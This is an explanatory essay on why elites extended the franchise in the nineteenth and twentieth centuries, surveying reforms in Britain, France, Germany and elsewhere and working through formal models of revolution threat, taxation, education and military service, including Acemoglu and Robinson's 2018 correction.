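# How voting rights were extended: economic influence, war and revolution, and what automation could change

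## Who could vote, and the explanations offered for why that changed

Suffrage, or the franchise, is the legal right to vote in elections for a legislature or an executive office. In 1800 few countries held such elections, and those that did usually let only men with property vote. By 1950 most industrial countries let nearly all adults vote. The change came through a long series of suffrage extensions, which are legal changes that give the vote to a class of people who lacked it. Most extensions needed the consent of an elite, meaning the people who held political power before the reform.

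That consent is hard to explain, because the new voters were poorer than the old ones and had reason to vote for taxes on the rich. The elite knew this. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) quotes Lord Elcho, a British opponent of reform in the 1860s, who warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". British taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927, partly because of the First World War.

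### Reforms in seven countries

The table lists the main legal changes. The British shares before 1918 come from *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022), a study of how members of Parliament voted on the franchise. The later British shares come from UK Parliament's *The vote for some*. The French and Swedish entries mostly follow Acemoglu and Robinson. The German entries come from the Bundestag's *The Empire (1871-1918)*, DW's *150 years of the Reichstag, German democracy* and Deutschlandmuseum's *Voting at 18!* (1972). The entries for New Zealand and American women come from a textbook chapter, CORE Econ's *The advance of democracy and its stalling*. A dash means there is no reliable share.

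| Country | Year | Legal change | Share with the vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1832 | Looser property requirements for men | 17.4% of adult men (11.8% before) |
| | 1867 | Looser again, mainly in towns | 33% of adult men |
| | 1884 | Looser again | About 55% of adult men |
| | 1918 | Virtually all men over 21; women over 30 with a property qualification | 78% of adults in 1919 (28% in 1910) |
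| | 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | Virtually all adults |
| France | 1830 | Vote for men with substantial property | About 0.75% of the population |
| | 1848 | All adult men | – |
| | 1850 | New restrictions remove 2.8 million men (reversed in 1851) | – |
| | 1945 | Women vote for the first time | Virtually all adults |
| Germany | 1867 | Adult men, in the North German Confederation | – |
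| | 1871 | Men over 25, in the new Empire | About 20% of the population |
| | 1918–19 | Women; voting age falls to 20 | Virtually all adults |
| Sweden | 1866 | Two-chamber parliament, with a restricted vote | – |
| | 1909 | All men, for one of the two houses | – |
| | 1918–21 | Full suffrage, women included | Virtually all adults |
| United States | 1870 | Constitution forbids exclusion by race | – |
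| | 1920 | Women | – |
| | 1965 | Federal enforcement of Black Americans' right to vote | Virtually all adult citizens |
| New Zealand | 1893 | Women, Māori included | Virtually all adults |
| Japan | 1889 | Men over 25 who paid enough direct tax | – |
| | 1925 | Men over 25 | – |
| | 1945 | Women; voting age falls to 20 | Virtually all adults |

Some of the shares are percentages of adult men and others are percentages of all adults. While women had no vote, the percentage of men who could vote was roughly double the percentage of all adults who could. The British figures of about 55 percent of men in 1884 and 28 percent of adults in 1910 are therefore consistent.

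The share of men who could vote also varied widely within the UK. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, estimates that registered voters made up no more than 16.6 percent of adult men at the election of 1847, and probably nearer 15 percent, since some men held votes in several constituencies. The maximum was 20.8 percent in England and 7.5 percent in Ireland. One rule gave the vote to borough householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year in rent. At most 9 percent of men qualified under this rule in Stoke, and at most 25 percent in Lambeth, a London borough where property cost more.

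Electorates could grow without reform. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, a worldwide statistical history of suffrage, cites Imperial Brazil, where inflation reduced the real value of the income requirement until, according to one historian, only beggars and vagabonds failed to meet it.

### A legal vote and a vote that counts

Imperial Germany is the standard example of the gap between the two. From 1871 nearly every man over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament, by an equal, direct and secret ballot. Soldiers on active service and men on poor relief were excluded. No law or budget could pass without the Reichstag's consent, but the Kaiser appointed the chancellor, who did not need a majority there, and parliament had little control over foreign and military policy. Nor was the ballot always secret in practice. DW reports that some early elections had no booths,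 official ballot papers or ballot boxes, and according to Acemoglu and Robinson, landlords controlled the vote in the countryside.

The same men also voted for the parliament of Prussia, the Empire's largest state, under much worse rules. Becker and Hornung (2020) explain in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise* that officials ranked the voters of each municipality by the direct tax they paid, then divided them into three classes that each contributed a third of the revenue. Each class chose the same number of delegates, who elected the members of parliament. On average the top class held fewer than 5 percent of voters, and a vote in it weighed about 17.5 times as much as a vote in the bottom class. Voters chose the delegates by a public show of hands. The Social Democrats, the workers' party, won no seat in this parliament until 1908, although by 1912 they were the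 largest group in the Reichstag.

Germans increasingly acted as if the Reichstag vote was worth having. Turnout rose from 50.7 percent in 1871 to 84.9 percent in 1912, according to the Bundestag. A historian interviewed by DW argues that a government without a Reichstag majority could barely act in domestic affairs. But voters could not remove the government until the constitution changed in October 1918.

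Whether Germany fits a theory can depend on how a scholar classifies it. Acemoglu and Robinson count it as a country where the elite responded to unrest with welfare programmes and withheld democracy. Przeworski objects that Germany adopted broad male suffrage at unification, and that Acemoglu and Robinson have to rely on ad hoc arguments that it was ineffective. Statistical measures also differ on whether to count legal rights alone. Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage* (2025) does so, using estimates from V-Dem, a large academic project on democracy, that count universal male suffrage as 50 percent. Our World in Data's *Universal right to vote in practice* uses an index that scores voting rights as zero unless the legislature and the chief executive are both elected. By those rules, Imperial Germany would score near 50 percent on the first measure and zero on the second.

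### Three explanations and their rivals

Economic influence is the oldest of the three explanations. Governments and employers depended on people without the vote for taxes and labour, and those people could refuse to cooperate unless they got something in return. In CORE Econ's account, owners of firms drew power from their wealth, and workers drew it from their numbers and their ability to act together, which was easier in factories and cities than on scattered farms. In another version, rulers extend rights without pressure from below because they expect to profit, for instance through better work or more willing taxpayers. In both versions, dependence alone doesn't explain the change, since elites had lived off other people's labour for centuries without offering them a vote.

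The military explanation is that governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers. A mass army enlists a large share of a country's men, usually by conscription, and a government may have to offer them something in return for fighting. Some laws tied the vote directly to military service. Under the French constitution of 1795, a man could qualify for the vote by paying a direct tax or by having served in a military campaign. Britain's 1918 Act gave servicemen the vote at 19 and took it from conscientious objectors for five years. Imperial Germany fits this explanation poorly too, since it conscripted men but barred them from voting while they served. The statistical evidence so far is mixed. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, find a worldwide relationship between conscription and democratization but call it complicated, and Przeworski reports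 that the size of the army "never matters" in his tests.

Acemoglu and Robinson defend the third explanation, the threat of revolution, meaning the elite's belief that excluded people could soon overthrow the regime or gravely damage it. They argue that promising money is not enough to end the threat, because the elite could stop paying once the crowds went home. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise of future benefits because whoever makes it will later be free to break it. On their view, extending the vote solves the problem because the elite no longer controls decisions about future taxes.

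These three explanations are hard to distinguish in practice. The First World War mobilised millions of soldiers, made factory labour scarce and ended with revolutions in Russia and Germany, so any of them could explain a reform passed in 1918.

Three rival accounts give less weight to what excluded people could do to the elite. One holds that values changed after the Enlightenment, so that excluding most of the population came to look unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the writings of Rousseau and Paine circulated throughout Europe early in the nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratized long after France and Britain. That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't explain who qualified for the vote. Bateman, in *Redefining the Nation*, argues that ideas of political community shaped who did. He draws on work that credits the new idea of the "respectable and independent"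 working man with leading British reformers to seek votes for male householders instead of all men.

The second rival explanation is competition within the elite. A party or faction that expects new voters to be grateful has a motive to enfranchise them even if they pose no threat. Historians often explain the British reform of 1867 as a contest between Disraeli and Gladstone. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Disraeli's Conservatives lost the next election, but that shows at most that the party miscalculated. The explanation looks strongest for women's suffrage. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in 44 percent of the countries that enfranchised women, the reform came gradually, after some men already had the vote. She argues that in such cases politicians backed it when they faced competition and believed that women would favour their party. Przeworski likewise concludes that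 poorer men won the vote by fighting for it, and that the parties they joined then treated women's suffrage as a means of winning elections.

The last rival explanation is that a rising middle class drove the change. If the middle class holds power only some of the time and, like the poor, would gain from taxing the very rich, it can tilt future elections its way by giving workers the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson set out this logic themselves but see little sign of it in Britain beyond a few radical MPs, and in France the largely middle-class Republicans did not favour universal male suffrage in 1848.

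More than one of these explanations can be true. Basu and colleagues combine party advantage and pressure from below in a single calculation, in which legislators compare what they would lose by admitting new voters with what they would lose by keeping them out.

### Usefulness, bargaining power and force

Describing people as "needed" by the elite conflates three things. People are useful if others profit from what they do. They have bargaining power if they can win concessions by withholding labour, taxes or service. They may also be able to use force, whether or not anyone profits from their work.

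Slavery shows that people's labour can be valuable without giving them bargaining power. When Buenos Aires introduced universal suffrage for free men in 1821, about 12 percent of the population was not free, and the value of their labour did not win them the vote. Early Peruvian rules came close to making usefulness the test for voting, since a man could qualify by working in a "useful industry", but only if he was not a servant or day labourer. Workers and soldiers have bargaining power only if they can credibly refuse to work or fight. That depends on how well they are organised, whether they have savings to live on during a strike, and how easily an employer or a general can replace them.

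In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor never strike. They can only use force to seize the country's capital stock, which a population without jobs could in principle do. A general strike stops production and may also look like the start of an uprising. Sweden's 1909 reform followed a strike for the vote, and it is not obvious whether the Swedish elite feared the lost production or an uprising.

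### Winning the vote and keeping it

Most of this literature is about how people gained the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote can't be taken back, arguing that exclusion becomes difficult once people have the vote and parties have formed. Przeworski leaves contractions of the suffrage out of his analysis because they "entail different theoretical considerations". Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but there have been many cases of disenfranchisement, which means taking the vote from people who had it, by law or by practices such as poll taxes and intimidation. France disenfranchised voters in 1850, and many American states disenfranchised Black citizens after the Civil War.

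The reasons a group won the vote may not explain whether it can keep it. Voters have parties, representatives and courts to defend them, so a group may keep a right that it could no longer win. But the strike or riot that forced the concession may be long past and no longer protect it. People can also lose an effective vote while keeping the legal one. CORE Econ notes that since 2010 India, Indonesia and Türkiye have slipped from democracy to "electoral autocracy", where elections continue but the conditions for democratic government are missing. If machines replaced most workers and soldiers, the people affected would already have the vote in most countries, so evidence about how groups won it would be only indirect evidence about whether they would keep it.

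### What each kind of evidence can show

The arguments rest on four kinds of evidence. One is the model, in which an author states assumptions about what people want and can do, then derives what they would choose. A model can show that an explanation is internally consistent, for instance that a self-interested elite might accept permanent taxation to avoid a revolution. It does not show whether any elite actually reasoned that way.

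Scholars use case histories to learn the order of events and the reasons people offered at the time. Those reasons warrant some suspicion, since a minister who warned Parliament of revolution was also trying to win a vote. Basu and colleagues also point out that studies of single successful reforms ignore failed attempts, and so risk overstating short-term causes such as riots.

A cross-country regression compares many countries over many years to test whether voting rights were extended more often when some factor was present, with other measured factors held constant. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen do this for Europe from 1820 to 1938. They measure the threat of revolution by revolutions in neighbouring countries rather than by unrest at home, which a reform campaign can itself produce. They find strong support for the threat explanation and some evidence that war triggered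 reform. However, the method cannot rule out unmeasured causes, and a revolution in a neighbouring country may spread democratic ideas as well as fear.

Natural experiments deal with unmeasured causes more directly, by using an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment. If chance alone decided which of two similar districts saw a riot, a later difference in how their representatives voted was probably caused by the riot. The accident often serves as an instrumental variable, something that changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way. Becker and Hornung use this method to test whether unequal voting weights in Prussia changed how members of parliament voted. Each municipality had its own tax thresholds, so a man with a given income might fall into the first class in a poor town and a lower one in a rich town. They therefore use the share of voters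 in the first class as an instrument for inequality of voting power, and find that more unequal constituencies elected members who voted for more liberal economic policies. However, that share may also have affected policy in ways other than through voting weights, since it reflects how rich and how industrial a place was. Even if the result is correct for Prussia between 1867 and 1903, it may not hold for other places or periods.

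## The model in which elites give the vote to prevent revolution

An elite facing unrest can pay people to stay at home, but this may fail because of the commitment problem. Acemoglu and Robinson work out when it fails, using a game between the rich and the poor that goes on indefinitely. The numbers below illustrate the argument and don't describe any country.

### The rules of the game

In the model, the poor are more than half of the population, so they would win any vote in which everyone took part. The rest are a rich elite who start with all the political power. Everyone owns some capital, which includes land, equipment and skills, and output depends on capital alone.

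| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of the population that is poor | 0.8 |
| H | Average capital per person | 1 |
| hᵖ | Capital of each poor person | 0.5 |
| hʳ | Capital of each rich person | 3 |
| A | Output per unit of capital in the market, where the state can tax it | 1 |
| B | Output per unit of capital at home, where it can't | 0.7 |
| τ | Tax rate | At most 0.3 |
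| β | Discount factor: value today of one unit of income next period | 0.9 |
| μ | Share of capital that survives a revolt, in periods when revolt is possible | 0.48 |
| q | Chance that revolt is possible in any given period | Varies |

Everyone pays the same tax rate, and the state divides the revenue equally among them. A tax of 30 percent raises 0.30 per person. A poor person pays 0.15 and a rich person pays 0.90, and each gets 0.30 back.

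Owners can avoid the tax by taking their capital out of the market and using it at home. A unit of capital earns (1 − τ)A after tax in the market, where τ is the tax rate, and B at home. If τ exceeds (A − B)/A, which is 0.3 here, everyone leaves the market and revenue falls to zero, so even a parliament elected mostly by the poor would not set the rate above 30 percent.

Revolt is possible only in some periods. With probability q the poor get an opening, perhaps because of a depression or a lost war, and a revolt would leave a share μ of the country's capital for them to divide. In other periods a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Each period then runs as follows:

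1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they don't, and they have the vote, they set the tax rate.
4. Owners put their capital to use in the market or at home, and people receive their incomes.

The elite's offer in step 2 covers only the current period. The elite cannot bind itself to a tax rate for the next period except by giving up the power to set it.

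### Why a temporary transfer may not be enough

If the elite concedes nothing, each poor person earns Ahᵖ = 0.50 a period. A revolt would give each of them μAH/λ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.60 a period from then on, since the poor would share whatever survives among themselves. Democracy would give each of them Bhᵖ + (A − B)H = 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 a period. So the poor will revolt if the elite offers nothing, but not if they have the vote.

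A rich person gets 3.0 a period with no concession, 2.4 in democracy, and nothing after a revolt. The elite would therefore rather extend the vote than face a revolt. It would like even more to pay the 30 percent tax only while the danger lasted.

Suppose the elite offers transfers instead of the vote. During the crisis the poor receive 0.65, as much as in democracy. When the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying and cuts the tax to zero, and the poor know this in advance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the income of 0.60 for ever that they would get from a revolution is worth 6.0 today (0.60 divided by 1 − 0.9). One period at 0.65 followed by 0.50 for ever is worth only 5.15, so they would revolt.

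The elite will pay again if the danger returns, though, so the value of its offer depends on q. If it pays the full 30 percent whenever revolt is possible and nothing otherwise, the poor can expect an average income, with later periods discounted, of

0.65 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.15

The subtracted term is the 0.15 that they lose in each quiet period. The offer is as good as a revolt when the whole expression equals 0.60, which happens at q ≈ 0.63. Acemoglu and Robinson call this threshold q*. If the threat recurs in more than about 63 percent of periods, the elite can keep power and prevent revolt with transfers alone. If it recurs less often, transfers alone lead to revolt, and in the original version of the result the elite extends the vote the first time revolt becomes possible.

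### Why a constant threat makes the vote less likely

In the model, the best-organised poor may never win the vote, because they can make the elite pay without it. If revolt is possible in 80 percent of periods, the elite can prevent it with a tax rate of about 24 percent in those periods, which is below the full rate. The vote matters most to people whose power is temporary, because it gives them lasting influence after the threat of revolt has passed.

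Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Britain and France extended the vote, while Bismarck's government in Germany responded to unrest with a welfare programme. The difference is puzzling because, in the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labour movement and by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, while Britain and France had insignificant unions and no strong socialist parties. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that German workers posed a serious threat often enough to trust that the benefits would continue.

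This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three countries and depends on discounting the Reichstag vote that nearly all German men over 25 already had. They also date Germany's large increase in redistribution to the 1920s, after democratization. If the Empire's transfers were small, it is less clear that those transfers prevented revolution.

The model is consistent with the reforms of 1918–19 if defeat made revolt more rewarding. At q = 0.8, transfers can give the poor at most 0.623 a period, which is more than they would get from a revolt when μ is 0.48. If μ rises to 0.51, a revolt would give them about 0.64, and only the vote, worth 0.65, will prevent it.

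Comparing many districts under one government is a better test. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) examines the zemstva, elected local assemblies that Tsar Alexander II created in 1864. The law set the number of peasant seats district by district. Peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863, as the model predicts and most rival theories do not.

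Their evidence does not fit the model's mechanism. If elites were appeasing restless peasants with other benefits instead of seats, the relationship between unrest and rural schooling should have been more positive in districts without a zemstvo than in districts with one, but it was more negative. These assemblies are also weak evidence about national suffrage, because peasants usually held only a minority of the seats.

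### Poverty, inequality and repression

All of this matters only if the poor would gain from a revolt. Without concessions, they would gain only if μAH/λ is greater than Ahᵖ, which means that μ must exceed λhᵖ/H, or 0.40 in the example. If each poor person owned 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the average stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 0.16. The poor would then accept a much more destructive revolt because they would have less to lose.

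They are also harder to satisfy. With capital of 0.2, a poor person would get 0.44 a period in democracy but 0.60 after a revolt at μ = 0.48, so even the vote would not prevent revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson exclude such cases by assumption, but they conclude that revolutions are hardest to prevent where democracy would do little for the poor.

Smaller changes in inequality move the threshold q*. If each poor person owns 0.55, transfers are enough once the threat recurs in more than about 30 percent of periods. At 0.50 the threat must recur in more than 63 percent of periods, and at 0.45 in more than 90 percent. Rising inequality can therefore lead an elite to extend the vote instead of making transfers, even if the poor are no better organised.

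Acemoglu and Robinson also present a second version of the model, in which people can invest. The rich invest and the poor can't afford to, so inequality grows until transfers no longer prevent a revolt. After the poor get the vote, they receive enough from taxes on the rich to start investing, and inequality falls. Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in England and Wales, where the Gini coefficient (0 if incomes are equal, 1 if one person receives everything) rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and fell to 0.443 by 1901. They concede that the data are not very reliable, and they attribute part of the fall to a growing share of skilled workers.

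An elite that redistributes early may avoid this path. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that South Korea and Taiwan did so when they feared communism. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, and neither democratized until much later. Land reform also suggests a gap in the argument for the vote, because it gives elites that can carry it out another way to solve the commitment problem. A government can stop a cash payment by doing nothing, but to reverse land reform it has to seize the land from the people who farm it.

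The elite can't choose repression in the 2000 model, but a lower μ can stand in for it. If soldiers and police can keep the rebels' potential gain below 40 percent of the capital stock, revolt is no longer worthwhile and the elite doesn't have to concede anything. In the poorer country, they would have to keep it below 16 percent. Repression that only makes opportunities for revolt rarer instead lowers q. The poor then have less reason to rely on future transfers, so the elite is more likely to have to extend the vote when an opportunity does come.

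The model also assumes that small concessions are safe for the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression* considers that excluded people might instead see concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy.

### The error in Proposition 1

Proposition 1 is the formal statement of the 2000 result. Below q* the elite extends the vote at the first threat, and above q* it pays temporary transfers. No revolution happens in either case. The proposition covers strategies that depend only on current circumstances, not on past behavior, which economists call Markov strategies.

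In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson published *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. The error is in the 2000 paper's claim about values of q below q*, and a reader can find it using only that paper's equations.

Suppose revolt is possible in 30 percent of periods, and the poor expect the elite to extend the vote at every threat, as in the proposition. The elite instead offers one period of transfers at the full rate. The calculation of q* assumed that the poor could expect only more temporary transfers. Here they expect to get the vote at the next threat, so accepting the transfers and waiting is worth 6.24 to them, compared with 6.0 for a revolt. They accept, and the elite gains by delaying. But if the elite delayed every time, the poor would never get the vote and would do better to revolt.

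Neither policy is an equilibrium, because someone would gain by changing their plan while everyone else kept to theirs. In the only remaining Markov equilibrium, both sides randomise. In the example, this happens for every value of q between about 14.5 and 63 percent.

| How often revolt is possible | Original Proposition 1 | With the error repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 14.5% of periods | Vote at the first threat | Vote at the first threat |
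| 14.5% to 63% | Vote at the first threat | Vote at some threats and transfers at others, with a small risk of revolution |
| More than 63% | Transfers only | Transfers only |

At q = 0.3, the elite responds to about a third of threats of revolution by extending the vote and to the rest by offering transfers. The poor revolt after about 4 percent of those offers, and this risk keeps the elite from offering transfers every time.

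The commitment problem and the surprising result both remain in the repaired model. As q rises from 14.5 to 63 percent, the chance that any one threat leads elites to extend the vote now falls gradually from certainty to zero.

The chance of reform per period rises with q and then falls. It is 5 percent when q is 5 percent, because threats are rare and elites extend the vote each time one occurs. It peaks at 14.5 percent, falls to about 10 percent when q is 30 percent, and reaches zero at q*. A country with more unrest could therefore reform either earlier or later than a calmer one, depending on the two countries' values of q.

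Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020), in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, responded to the correction by treating democratization as a matter of degree. Full democracy gives the poor 0.65 when 0.60 would prevent revolution, and the prospect of that surplus makes them willing to wait. If the elite can instead grant exactly as much representation as it needs to, the poor have nothing extra to wait for, so neither side has to randomise.

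Suppose that partial representation guarantees the poor some tax rate in quiet periods, and that the elite raises it to 30 percent during threats. To prevent revolution, the guaranteed rate has to be about 18 percent if revolt is possible in a tenth of periods, 14 percent if it is possible in three-tenths, 8 percent if it is possible in half, and zero if it is possible in 63 percent or more of periods. More frequent threats therefore lead to less representation, a prediction that the same researchers had tested in Russia.

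Reputation could also partly replace the vote as a way to make the elite's promises credible. In an appendix to the 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson let the poor remember whether the elite has kept its word. Transfers can then prevent revolt at lower values of q, down to about 0.18 in the example. At q = 0.3, the elite could keep its monopoly on power by paying a 14 percent tax even in quiet periods, because it would lose power at the next threat if it stopped.

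### What the model leaves out

In the model, the poor never strike, and a revolt always succeeds if they attempt it at the right moment. They also act as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rebels could prevent free riding by denying a share of the spoils to anyone who stayed at home. They acknowledge that each person may still stay at home because he expects everyone else to, but they set this problem aside.

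Ellis and Fender take up that problem in a 2011 model, which the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes. Each poor person has private information about how strong the regime is. They decide one after another whether to rebel, and each sees what the earlier ones did. A revolution requires all of them to rebel. Early on, one person with discouraging information can stop it. After enough others have joined, people may rebel even if their own information is discouraging.

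Extending the vote is all or nothing in the 2000 model, because a partial extension would change nothing unless it made the poor a majority of voters. Britain's 1832 reform left the poor far short of a majority. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would produce gradual reforms, though Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in “Why did the West extend the franchise?”*, argues that they misread the evidence on 1832. Buchheim and Ulbricht's later model lets the elite extend the vote to any number of people and does not assume that any political system is permanent.

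In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) argues that sharing power also strengthens the opposition's ability to use force, so the opposition has a commitment problem of its own. A ruler who foresees this may refuse to share power even if refusing causes a revolt.

The 2000 model assumes that the vote is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson dropped that assumption in a 2001 paper on coups. According to the economics blog afinetheorem (2016), in *A Theory of Democratic Transitions*, the elite in the later model can overthrow a democracy, but a coup causes a one-time loss of output, so the majority has to keep taxes low enough to make a coup unattractive.

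In the worked example, democracy costs each rich person 0.6 a period, which is worth 6.0 over an indefinite future. Suppose a coup is possible at any time, costs each rich person 4.0 and restores untaxed rule for good. The majority then has to limit the tax to 20 percent to deter one. That leaves the poor with 0.60 a period, exactly what a revolt would give them. If a coup cost any less, the vote would no longer be enough to prevent a revolution.

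In a model by Fearon and Francois (2021), the army's ability to carry out a coup declines over time, so democracy may become secure. But clear signs that this is happening can provoke a coup attempt.

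## Models in which rulers gain from giving taxpayers, workers or soldiers the vote

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite loses by extending the vote and extends it only because it would lose more in a revolution. But an elite might also extend the vote because it expects something in return, such as more revenue, a more productive workforce or an army that fights harder.

The numbers below are illustrative. Some come from the worked example for the revolution model, in which democracy costs each member of the rich fifth of the population 0.6 out of an income of 3.0 a period.

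### Taxpayers who can move or hide their wealth

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) argues that a government short of money may do better to bargain with taxpayers than to coerce them. The government lets taxpayers influence policy, and they pay more willingly. Taxpayers get better terms if they can easily move their assets out of the government's reach.

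Suppose a king wants to tax a merchant and a landowner who each own 100. The merchant can hide his goods or ship them abroad at a cost of 10, so he will evade any tax higher than that. The landowner can't move his fields, and selling them would cost him 50, so the king can take up to 50 from him. Suppose the king then offers each man control over how the crown spends his taxes, which each values at 15.

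The merchant would now pay up to 25. If the king asks for 20, the merchant's net cost falls from 10 to 5 and the king's revenue from him doubles. The king gains from this bargain if he values money spent as the merchant wishes more than half as much as money he can spend freely. A similar bargain with the landowner, at a tax of 60, raises the king's revenue from him by only a fifth, so the king gains only if he values money spent as the landowner wishes more than five-sixths as much as money he can spend freely. In many cases he would therefore bargain with the merchant and tax the landowner without a bargain.

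Bates and Lien developed their model with the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in mind, and it is about control over policy more than suffrage. In the model, people with nothing to tax gain no influence. This fits the property qualifications of the early nineteenth century but doesn't explain why governments later removed them. The theory would be wrong if rulers usually gave the most influence to owners who could not move their wealth out of reach of taxes. England seems to be a counterexample, because landowners dominated its Parliament for centuries and land cannot be moved. They may have had other ways to resist taxes, but in that case their influence did not come from the mobility of their wealth.

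Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), also start from property, but in their account the owners want protection more than influence over spending. Industrial growth creates groups with rising incomes and no political power, and they press for representation because they fear that a state run by the old elite will seize what they have earned. The old elite still makes the decision, but it gains little from sharing power. It gives way because the new groups have the means to challenge it.

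Ansell and Samuels expect democratization to be more likely where incomes are unequal, because that is a sign of rising new groups, and less likely where landownership is unequal, because that is a sign of an entrenched old elite. The revolution model also allows rising inequality to lead to reform, but there the new voters want to tax the rich, whereas redistribution from rich to poor isn't the issue in Ansell and Samuels's account. If taxes on the rich rose sharply after most reforms, that would count against their account. Their argument works best for the middle class, since labourers had little property for a state to seize.

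### Workers as skilled labour and as political allies

In Bourguignon and Verdier's *Oligarchy, Democracy, Inequality and Growth* (2000), an educated elite decides how much schooling to provide for the poor, who can't afford it. Education makes the whole economy more productive, which benefits the elite too. But educated people also take part in politics and vote for redistribution.

Suppose that only educated people take part in politics, so the rich fifth of the population keeps its majority until it has educated another fifth. Suppose also that losing the majority costs each rich person 0.6 a period in taxes, and that educating each further tenth of the population adds 0.12 to a rich person's income after school costs. If the rich stop just before they lose power, each gains almost 0.24. If they educate everyone, each gains 0.96 from higher productivity and loses 0.6 to taxes, a net gain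 of 0.36. The rich therefore do better by educating everyone and accepting democracy. If each tenth added only 0.09, each rich person would gain almost 0.18 by stopping early and 0.12 by educating everyone, so the rich would stop early.

This model assumes that education automatically leads to political participation, so the elite never passes a reform act. Prussia is a good reason to doubt that assumption, because it had mass primary schooling well before most of Europe but kept its three-class voting system until 1918. If an elite can educate workers without letting them vote on equal terms, it doesn't face the model's dilemma.

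In Llavador and Oxoby's *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (2005), the elite consists of landowners and industrialists, whose parties disagree about policies that help industry, such as tariff reform or spending on infrastructure. Factory workers also gain when industry grows, so their votes would help the industrialists' party. If landowners have 55 votes and industrialists have 45, adding 30 factory workers gives the industrial side a majority of 75 to 55. But the industrialists must control the government for long enough to change the law.

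In this model, workers can gain the vote without striking or threatening anyone if they share an economic interest with a faction that can enfranchise them. The model predicts that industrialists will push for factory workers to get the vote and that landowners will oppose this. Britain's 1867 reform is hard to reconcile with that prediction, because a Conservative government with strong landed support gave the vote to many urban workers.

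### Soldiers who have to be willing to fight

Conscription doesn't ensure that soldiers fight well. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, ask how an elite with a mass army could motivate its soldiers. The elite can promise soldiers money after the war, but this raises the same commitment problem as paying people not to revolt, so the vote may again be the more credible promise.

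Events in each period of the model happen in this order:

1. Everyone learns whether the country is at war.
2. In peacetime, the elite decides whether to extend the vote. It can't do so during a war.
3. The government sets taxes and transfers. In wartime, the elite may also promise to extend the vote when the war ends.
4. If there is a war, each citizen decides whether to fight hard, which is costly to him.
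5. The country wins if enough citizens fight hard. If it loses, the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on.

The state catches some citizens who shirk and permanently stops their transfers. Future transfers therefore give citizens a reason to fight, but only if they expect the state to keep paying.

Another war is more likely just after a war than after a long peace. Ticchi and Vindigni call these conditions unstable and stable peace. In unstable peace, the elite expects to need its soldiers again soon. If it breaks its promise to them, they will not fight hard in the next war and the country will lose. In stable peace, the elite can expect to get away with a broken promise for longer.

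In a numerical example, the chance of war in the next period is 50 percent in unstable peace and 5 percent in stable peace. Fighting hard is as bad for a citizen as losing 0.7 in income, and the state catches half of those who shirk. The discount factor is still 0.9 and the maximum tax rate 30 percent. With these values, the elite's best policy depends on how damaging a defeat would be.

| Share of income lost after a defeat | What the elite does |
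|---|---|
| Less than 38% | Makes no concession and loses the war |
| 38% to 54% | Promises the vote during the war and grants it afterwards |
| More than 54% | Keeps power and pays transfers |

If the loss is 45 percent, extending the vote costs each rich person the equivalent of 6.0 today. Breaking a promise to extend it has an expected cost of about 7.2 in unstable peace, so the elite keeps its word. In stable peace, breaking a promise costs only about 3.8, so the highest tax the elite would keep paying is about 17 percent. Soldiers need to expect at least 21 percent in stable peace, even if the elite pays the full 30 percent in wartime and unstable peace. The elite can therefore credibly promise soldiers the vote, but not enough money.

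If the enemy is more dangerous, the elite doesn't need to extend the vote, because it would lose too much by cheating its soldiers, even in stable peace. Against a weaker enemy, it makes no concession. Ticchi and Vindigni say this is because concessions cost more than a limited defeat, which is only part of the reason. In the example, if defeat would cost between 20 and 38 percent of income, the elite would prefer democracy to losing the war, but it can't get that outcome because citizens know it would break its promise after winning.

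The vote also has to be worth more to soldiers than the transfers the elite can credibly offer. If fighting hard lowered a citizen's payoff by less than about 0.55, modest transfers would motivate him, and the elite would never extend the vote.

Ticchi and Vindigni assume a mass army, so their elite never chooses between conscripts and professionals. In the example, democracy costs the rich fifth of the population 12 percent of national income. This suggests that the elite would do better to hire a professional army and keep the vote to itself if that army could win the same wars for less. This is more likely if wars are small or if a few well-trained soldiers can replace many conscripts. Where transfers are enough to motivate conscripts, a professional army would have to be cheaper still.

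The theory therefore doesn't predict that war in general leads to democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni cite Brian Downing's argument that early modern warfare destroyed representative institutions in continental Europe, and note that professional armies fought those wars.

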